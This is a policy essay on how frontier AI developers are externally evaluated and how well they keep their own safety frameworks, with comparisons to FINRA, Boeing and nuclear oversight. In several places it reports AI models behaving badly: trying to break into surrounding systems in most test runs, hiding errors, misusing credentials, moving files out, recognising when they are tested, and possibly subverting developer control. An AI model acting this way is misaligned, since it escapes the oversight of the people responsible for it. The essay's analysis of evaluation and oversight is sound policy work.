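UK AISI also does research and builds software that other testers use, so comparing money per model tested would misleadingly make CAISI look far more efficient. The GPT-5 result is better evidence of value, because it led to a safer product. It also shows that a government can assemble a team good enough to find dangerous faults in a leading company's model. Despite its funding, UK AISI had a containment failure of its own in July.

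Some private evaluators now have more money than CAISI. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, nearly five times CAISI's annual budget, though donors may pay it over several years. The main testers compare as follows:

| | People and money | Access to unreleased models | Classified knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | Most of the specialists, and their own computing power | Full access to their own models, from the start of training | Only what officials share with them |
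| CAISI | About 30 staff and $15 million a year | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Available through other US agencies |
| UK AISI | Roughly ten times CAISI's funding | Voluntary agreements with four developers | Available through the British government |
| METR | About $71 million in recent commitments, plus free computing from developers | Depends on each agreement | Harder to obtain than for a government office |

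### What money would not buy

A bigger budget would let CAISI hire more people, but not necessarily the people it most needs. Rasser wants Congress to allow "excepted service" pay, which would free the office from the ordinary federal salary rules. More money would also not guarantee CAISI freedom to operate. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI, attributes its success to "political will early on, freedom to operate, funding, and attracting top talent".

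The commerce secretary can dismiss CAISI's leaders at will, and the office's remit has changed with the administration, so its verdicts could look political. Rasser proposes giving the leaders fixed, staggered terms, protecting the office's funding and requiring written findings. These changes would cost very little, but a president would have to accept less control over the office.

Early access is harder to secure, and without it CAISI could have $100 million a year and still see each model too late. Trump's executive order of 2 June asked agencies to set up voluntary evaluations up to 30 days before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends partly on the company's monitoring,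 which outsiders cannot assess by sending prompts to the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do embedded evaluations itself, but the argument fits what happened at OpenAI.

Models that recognise when they are being tested make the problem worse. Apollo Research (2026) therefore wants outside evaluators to have "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Only the developer can provide this access.

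Developers lack the government's classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers, and they cannot buy it. Rasser proposes bringing staff from the National Security Agency and the national laboratories into the testing office on loan, and giving the office a secure computing facility for classified work. Companies and officials therefore each have some of the knowledge needed for tests involving biological weapons.

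### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders gained much better access in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models in a pilot exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September the heads of several companies went further and promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's.

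Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team this access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks.

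Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them. The Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (Syzov, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed information.

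These terms let Anthropic remove less than it could from the assessment of its AI research that METR published in November. Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from that assessment. Fixed categories should make such cuts harder, but a company that interprets the categories itself can still stretch them. An independent referee who could see the disputed passages would be a better judge.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They cover particular projects:

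- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It has also provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring again.
- Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
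- Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, is the fourth evaluator.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, says that the evaluators publish independently but the company can request delays.

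The rule on interviews is more restrictive. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system failed for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protection is useful, but readers may learn only that some information is missing.

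Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to sign. But he thinks they fall short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give evaluators employee-level access. That criticism seems fair, since OpenAI describes access to "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, chosen to suit each project. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. A four-month pilot is a start on this.

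Working on the developer's premises also has a security advantage, because the evaluator does not have to keep the developer's secrets on its own systems. METR disclosed in August that in two security incidents this year, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

### Why access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure this access produces useful results. An evaluator may see a great deal inside a company and still be unable to reach a firm conclusion or give outsiders reason to believe one.

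METR's assessment at Anthropic had both problems. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Different analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

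METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. Neither more access nor leaving the question to the company would therefore have settled the matter.

Better methods can make access more useful. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told a conference in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights. She also warned evaluators against testing a model without its harness, or scaffolding, because a weaker model with a better harness can outperform a stronger model.

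Apollo's answer, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is to have evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. At OpenAI it will examine four:

- Training did not give models a reason to subvert the company's control.
- Demanding tests do not lead models to attempt subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

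If an evaluator finds even one attempt in the company's internal records, the third claim is false, whatever the company thinks of its safeguards. Finding no attempts is weaker evidence, for the same reasons that 300 clean trials are inconclusive, and the evaluators would need to report how much of the records they searched.

Even good evidence may have no effect if the company can ignore it. Apollo itself says that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they carry little weight in decisions about development. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The comparison with bank examiners fails here because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Publishing a critical report may still embarrass a company into changing course, but only if the evaluator is independent enough to write one.

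### How independent the evaluators are

METR is funded by donations and takes no money from frontier developers, though they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it cannot remove. In one report, METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it from auditing Anthropic. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

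Curi describes two cases that critics have raised. In the first, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replies that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. In the second, an Anthropic employee left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models.

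The second reply is strong because UK AISI also recruited heavily from developers, and CEPA thinks this helped it win developers' trust. An evaluator that refused to hire from frontier companies would struggle to find people who understood how those companies work. Disclosure and waiting periods are more practical than a ban, particularly now that the companies in the White House accord must find outside auditors by the end of December.

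Critics also attack some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members concerned about AI catastrophes. An evaluator who already expected a catastrophe might be too alarmed, whereas one with friends at Anthropic might be too lenient. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report doesn't fit either bias well, because METR agreed with the company about the catastrophic risk but not about the early-warning threshold. That doesn't prove METR is impartial, but readers can check its reasoning without knowing its employees' beliefs, provided the company has not redacted the evidence.

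Evaluators from other backgrounds would have different conflicts of interest. The defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for paying clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complains that many evaluations measure only performance and not, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. These developers have the expertise, but each would have a commercial reason to find fault with its rivals' models and to learn their secrets.

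AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others in the field, proposes conditions that would deal with several of these problems. It calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. The letter also calls for several evaluators at each company who are free to report where they disagree. This would help with bias of every kind, because a lenient evaluator and an alarmed one could examine the same records.

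Goodfire's work at OpenAI shows why the conditions matter. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire turned down. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but these ties give the public less reason to treat its findings as an outside check.

Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public money could reduce evaluators' dependence on donors and on free computing power from the companies they assess. The law would also need to guarantee evaluators' access and protect their appointments from politicians. Otherwise, evaluators would be in much the same position as CAISI.

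## Whether companies keep to the standards they write

As long as evaluators have no legal right of access, outsiders depend on developers to follow their own rules. Checking whether they do is hard, because most of the rules are vague and a company can rewrite any rule it finds too burdensome.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, to share information about dangers, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. The companies said they would follow the commitments until laws on the same subjects took effect.

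*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the commitments. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the phrase described.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average was 52%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. All six were also among the first seven signatories, so we can't tell from the scores whether belonging to the Forum made a difference. These companies may also have had more frontier models to write about.

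The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged only a little over half. The three indicators for this commitment were security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights.

A company that scored zero may have kept its commitment without publishing evidence of it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences where thieves can read about them. Some signatories hardly develop models of their own, so the commitment to protect model weights barely applied to them. The scores also can't show whether a company would have done the same without the commitments.

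The study is therefore better evidence of whether the public can check companies' promises than of whether companies keep them. Nearly a year and a half after the first companies signed, the public could not tell whether most of them were protecting their model weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making such promises, companies should report what they have done. The White House accord of 2026 at least calls for public plans by a set date.

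### What the safety frameworks promise

Companies publish their safety frameworks, which makes their promises easier to examine. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

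Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are unsurprising in such a young field. Their criteria are also demanding, and follow an earlier proposal by a group that included one of them. It is more useful to compare each company with what others already promise. A company that adopted the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would have scored 54%, three times the median.

The gap was widest in governance, where a company combining all the best practices would have scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. A company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without inventing a new test, so the immaturity of testing science can't explain these low scores. It better explains the low scores on analysing and evaluating risk, where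 even a company combining all the best practices would have scored only 39%.

These scores measure what companies promise, not what they do. A company with a high score could ignore its framework, and one with a low score could still test carefully. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has 33 indicators in six areas and covers more of companies' actual practice, but it covers their frameworks in less depth.

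Vague wording makes compliance even harder to judge. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing steps as important as pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can release the model and still say it complied with its policy.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI changed their rules

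Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had weakened some commitments without clearly justifying the change. Anthropic and OpenAI have each revised their rules in both directions:

| Date | Change | Direction | Reason the company gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | OpenAI might release a "critical risk" model if a rival already had a similar one | Looser | For the revision as a whole, a sharper focus and clearer guidance |
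| May 2025 | Anthropic's stricter security standard stopped covering sophisticated insiders | Looser | Described as minor, with details in a changelog |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone and added regular risk reports | Looser on delays, tighter on disclosure | A collective action problem, unclear thresholds and the political climate |
| April 2026 | A trust that helps govern Anthropic gained the power to request outside review of risk reports and approve the reviewers | Tighter | None in the summary |
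| May 2026 | Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Apparently looser | To track the danger better |
| August 2026 | OpenAI required stronger isolation and monitoring, and began rewriting its framework | Tighter | More capable models and the Hugging Face incident |

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy the most significant yet. The company had promised to add stated safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability, and to stop if it could not add them in time. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as requiring the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

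Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with two lists: measures the company plans to take whatever its rivals do, and stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also wrote that its models could now pass most quick biology tests. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Slower studies finished after more powerful models had arrived. Anthropic added that the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

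The first reason, uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold, comes from experience and fits the other evidence that tests measure rare dangers poorly. But that uncertainty could equally justify pausing earlier, so it does not by itself justify dropping a promise to pause. The decision rests mainly on the argument about rivals. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise in anticipation.

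It did add some useful obligations. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months and publish safety goals, which it grades itself against. About once a year, outsiders check whether it followed its own procedures. If it relies heavily on rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead with a risky model, the board and the trust must both approve.

Two smaller changes raise more suspicion because of their timing. Anthropic's policy history (2026) shows that the company narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, the same month it first put that standard into effect. It rewrote the threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, and in June it released Mythos 5, whose biology verdict it described as much less clear than those for earlier models.

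The February version of that threshold covered models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams backed by experts. By the autumn, Anthropic was asking whether a model could replace world-leading experts, which looks harder to reach. When a company changes a standard just as its models approach it, a one-sentence explanation isn't enough to show that the models' progress didn't prompt the change. Both changes may still be sound, because a threshold aimed at the wrong danger doesn't protect anyone, and it is very difficult to stop a skilled thief on the company's own staff.

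OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework refers to competition more directly. The company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025), but it might now release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) emphasised stronger requirements and clearer guidance. Fortune reports that experts were divided, with several praising the company for publishing the update.

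One reasonable argument for such a rule is that withholding a dangerous model protects the public less if criminals can already use a rival's. But if several companies adopt the rule, the risk they accept can keep rising. Suppose each would release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one on sale. After ten successive releases at that limit, the riskiest model would be about 2.6 times as risky as the one at the start. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards in this way.

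In August 2026, OpenAI moved in the other direction. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its framework because models were reaching critical thresholds, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI said the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

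Both companies now also keep separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published one in May for California and the EU, and said its voluntary framework included practices beyond what the law required. SB 53 penalises a developer that breaks its own framework. If a court decided that "framework" meant only the legal document, the more ambitious promises would remain voluntary.

### Why a company might loosen a rule it supports

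In the earlier example of two developers, each earned more by rushing its tests, whatever the other did. But companies release models repeatedly, and one that loosens its rules can expect its rival to respond.

Suppose two companies start with strict rules and each earns $10 billion a round. The first to loosen its rules earns $12 billion in that round. If its rival then does the same, each earns $9 billion a round from then on. The first company has gained $2 billion once and loses $1 billion in every later round, so loosening pays only if it expects fewer than two later rounds. Two patient companies could therefore keep strict voluntary rules for years without a regulator.

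But each company must be able to see what the other is doing. If one loosens its standards and its rival takes three rounds to notice, the first company gains $6 billion and comes out ahead unless at least six more rounds follow. Vague frameworks and secrecy about security make loosening harder to notice. An executive may also have little reason to care about later rounds if they believe that the first company to build a far more capable system will dominate the industry for good.

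Anthropic's public reasoning resembles that of a company that wants strict rules for everyone but will not follow them if it is the only one doing so, although Anthropic stresses safety research and influence rather than revenue.

An appendix to Anthropic's policy is meant to preserve some cooperation among AI companies. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk, provided it keeps that lead. If all its close competitors can show strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, and delay if it must. The appendix contains no promise to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when delay would hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic also admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

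Both companies accept that voluntary action won't solve this. Anthropic's policy says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for their systems' safety and which arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act collectively and for governments to change developers' incentives. If the companies are right about their own incentives, they should not be the only ones enforcing the rules.

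### Telling learning from competitive pressure

A company can announce the same revision in the same words whether it has learned something or is giving in to competition. Timing is one clue, since a revision made long before any model approaches the limit is easier to trust than one made the month before a release. The reason for the change also matters, because a test result, unlike a rival's release, can show that a rule was badly designed.

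Another sign that a company is learning is that it sometimes finds even a burdensome rule too weak. Most of the obligations Anthropic added in 2026 concern reporting and review, which are far less burdensome than delaying a model. OpenAI's changes in August demanded more of the company.

Internal records would be better evidence than any of this. If drafts showed that Anthropic's staff proposed the new weapons threshold months before anyone tested Mythos 5, suspicion about the threshold's timing would mostly disappear. An embedded evaluator could check this without publishing the drafts. Anthropic's later behaviour would also be evidence, because its explanation about competition would look like an excuse if its rivals adopted strong safeguards and it still refused to match them.

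Judging by the public evidence, OpenAI added its release clause in 2025 and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause mainly because of competition, though Anthropic had also learned that its thresholds were unclear. OpenAI's 2026 changes look more like a response to what it learned from an attack on another company.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider developers' safety promises worthless. "Worthless" goes too far, because Anthropic says it developed better filters for dangerous requests to meet the old policy, so the policy did affect what the company built. Companies seem able to keep rules whose burden they can bear alone, but that is less reassuring about rules that would require them to stop.

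### Staff warnings at OpenAI

Employees can see whether a company follows its rules in ways that people scoring its published documents cannot. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (New York Times, 29 September 2026) reported that two employees emailed top executives before the Hugging Face attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the models had to come out on time, and the employees said the company added no security measures in response to their warnings.

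According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (Yang, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes all safety reports and concerns seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and acts promptly when independent researchers report flaws. But the researchers told the newspaper that OpenAI had at first disregarded their reports of bugs, some of which exposed staff messages and could have exposed customers' chats. Dated copies of the reports and replies would show who is right. Pusateri acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its development.

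OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) supports the two employees on one point. It says that before the attack, the company mainly monitored internal use of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. The emails were also written before the attack, so they can't reflect hindsight.

Other complaints are harder to assess. Wang (2026) reports in *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* that David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's risk framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier releases, resigned and wrote that the company rushed from one launch to the next without enough care. Few people were better placed to judge whether OpenAI took its framework seriously, but people who resign in protest are not representative of staff.

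*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) covers three former workers who say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. The company also disputes a Financial Times report that it disbanded its preparedness team in July, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). An outsider can't resolve either dispute from the public statements.

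### When companies have held back

Companies have also held back models, paused training and accepted higher computing costs for the sake of safety. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to stop the activity. This rule is much more precise than most in the published frameworks, and an auditor could check whether staff followed it.

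OpenAI would not have done this if it cared only about speed, but it also judged for itself when it had done enough. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that its model Astra had reached the critical threshold for hacking, and that the safeguards were good enough to release it. Later that month, ifeng's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced model and would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

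Developers also publish findings that reflect badly on them. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. With production safeguards off, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while the newer Astra never did. The comparison makes Astra look good, but OpenAI did not have to publish the older model's figure.

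In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In these incidents, models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). These disclosures are useful, but they cannot show how many incidents a company left out. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI left out most of its incidents.

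Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024 and voluntarily reported several small failures. It had completed one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic then extended the interval between evaluations to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed work. The change may well have improved the tests, but Anthropic set the new deadline itself after missing the old one.

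## What other industries show about self-regulation

Anthropic could set itself a longer testing deadline after missing the first because nobody outside the company had to agree. Most older industries have given somebody else a say in such decisions. Four American examples and an experiment with pollution auditors in India divided the work in different ways:

| | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who checks the tester | Who can act on a failure |
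| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brokerage firms | FINRA, with approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | FINRA's examiners | The SEC | FINRA, subject to SEC review |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Boeing, with some employees approving work for the FAA | The FAA | The FAA |
| Nuclear plants | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the legal minimum, and an industry institute asks for more | The plant's operator | The institute's visiting teams and the NRC | The NRC |
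| Company accounts before 2002 | The accounting profession | An audit firm the company hires | Other audit firms | The SEC |
| Company accounts since 2002 | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), with SEC approval | An audit firm the company hires | The PCAOB | The PCAOB and the SEC |
| Gujarat's factories before the trial | Public authorities | An auditor the factory hires | Almost nobody | The state pollution board |
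| Gujarat's factories in the trial | Public authorities | An auditor chosen by lot | Engineering colleges that repeat some readings | The state pollution board |

None of these industries wrote its own rules, inspected itself and set its own penalties without government oversight. Auditing came closest, until Congress ended that arrangement in 2002 after a series of scandals.

### FINRA and its supervisor

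FINRA, the model for Hassabis's proposed AI body, shows that an industry can pay for serious supervision of itself. It oversees about 3,200 brokerage firms and their 630,000 registered staff, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Brokerage firms have to register with the SEC and join FINRA. Their fees provide most of its income, and it receives no taxpayer money. FINRA spent about $1.7 billion in 2025, more than 100 times CAISI's annual budget.

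FINRA can also punish its members. In 2025 it barred 187 people from the industry, suspended 235 and expelled one firm. According to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, it imposed $74.2 million in fines, which it may spend only on certain purposes, such as educating investors.

Expulsions were more common between 2004 and 2008, when FINRA and its predecessors expelled an average of 21 firms a year. The number of member firms has since fallen by only about a third. In InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*, a securities lawyer attributes the wider fall in cases partly to a strong stock market and partly to FINRA settling problems with firms informally. Informal settlements may fix problems sooner, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell whether firms are behaving better or FINRA has become more lenient.

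The SEC approves FINRA's rules and examines its work, and in the 1990s it had to intervene at FINRA's main predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. The association ran the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers who traded on it. The SEC (1996) found that the association had enforced its rules inadequately, partly because of the dealers' "undue influence", and had failed to look properly into a pricing convention that restricted competition among them. The association neither admitted nor denied the findings. Instead of paying a fine, it had to spend $100 million on better enforcement and hire a consultant approved by the SEC, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Comes Down Hard on Parent of Nasdaq*. It also had to give the public more seats on its board.

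FINRA now wants to reverse part of that remedy. Its board has 10 industry members, a chief executive and between 11 and 14 public members. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that in November FINRA asked the SEC to let industry members outnumber public ones by one or two. FINRA argues that its old conflict of interest ended when its predecessor gave up Nasdaq in 2006, and that professional staff control enforcement decisions. The first point is fair, but the board approves the budget that pays those staff. FINRA cannot make the change without the SEC's consent.

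FINRA's worst failures came from trusting its members too much. Between 2003 and 2005, its predecessor received credible warnings from at least five sources that certificates of deposit sold by Allen Stanford's firm might be fraudulent. One was a letter from the SEC calling the returns "too good to be true". In a review of its own examinations, FINRA (2009) found that staff had ended an investigation early because they doubted that the certificates fell under securities law. Staff did not investigate the suspected fraud until 2008. Customers had about $1.5 billion in the certificates in October 2004 and about $7.2 billion when the SEC closed the scheme in 2009.

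Bernard Madoff hid his fraudulent business from FINRA's examiners, who relied mostly on what his firm told them. A later review recommended that FINRA end its "virtual total reliance on data provided by member firms" and check some of it with banks and independent auditors. AI evaluators have a similar problem when they depend on information from the developer, as METR did in reviewing Mythos 5.1.

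The government's own examiners did no better. A review for the SEC found that they left many contradictions unresolved and did not contact Madoff's clients to check his statements, although several of those clients were funds registered with the SEC. Government supervision can correct a captured industry body, as it did in 1996, but only if the supervisors check the facts for themselves.

### What an AI version would lack without the state

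A developer could refuse to join the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or leave after a bad result, and keep selling its models, whereas a brokerage firm that left FINRA would lose its right to operate. The authority would also have no outside body to approve its rules, hear appeals or remove the influence of its largest members.

Expelling a member is harder for a self-regulator that has few of them. FINRA can expel one firm and still have about 3,200 members. If an AI self-regulator funded equally by three companies expelled one, it would lose a third of its income, so its staff would have a strong reason to choose a milder penalty.

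Congress could make membership compulsory, but it would then probably have to provide government supervision too. As the National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News* (2024) explains, US constitutional doctrine generally requires a government body to supervise any private organisation that a statute gives a regulatory role. In November 2024 an appeals court held that FINRA could not use a fast-track procedure to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, and FINRA changed its rules to match.

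In April 2026 a district judge dismissed Alpine's wider challenge, holding that FINRA is a private body that is "subordinate to the SEC", according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Alpine plans to appeal, Financial Planning reports in *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. If the ruling stands, Congress could probably create an AI version of FINRA, but the ruling would give little support to one that could ban models without a government agency overseeing it.

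### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers do much of the certification of their own designs. At Boeing, selected employees approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf, though Boeing pays their salaries. The FAA sets the rules and makes the final decision, but relies on the company for most of the testing.

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful and extended it to lower speeds, but key FAA officials did not learn of this. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

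In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. Congressional investigators also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did approval work for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

Delegating work to manufacturers does not always end this way. US airlines flew from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash, and the FAA delegated certification work throughout. But with the Boeing 737 MAX, the agency relied on Boeing to report when a feature had changed enough to need another review. Frontier developers also modify models after testing them. An AI standard should therefore require them to report such changes and let the outside tester decide which ones need new tests.

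The Boeing 737 MAX crashes suggest that a legal power to block a product is not enough. The FAA had that power but did not understand what it was approving. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information, gave the FAA a say over which of their employees could act on its behalf, and introduced penalties for pressuring those employees.

### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

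American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years, watch people at work and rate the plant. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but the heads of the member companies learn how one another's plants have done. A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

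This is the best American example of companies policing one another, but INPO had the NRC's help. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC shut the plant in March 1987 over reports that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's board that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO pressed for deeper changes than a regulator might have demanded, but its complaints had much more effect after the NRC closed the plant.

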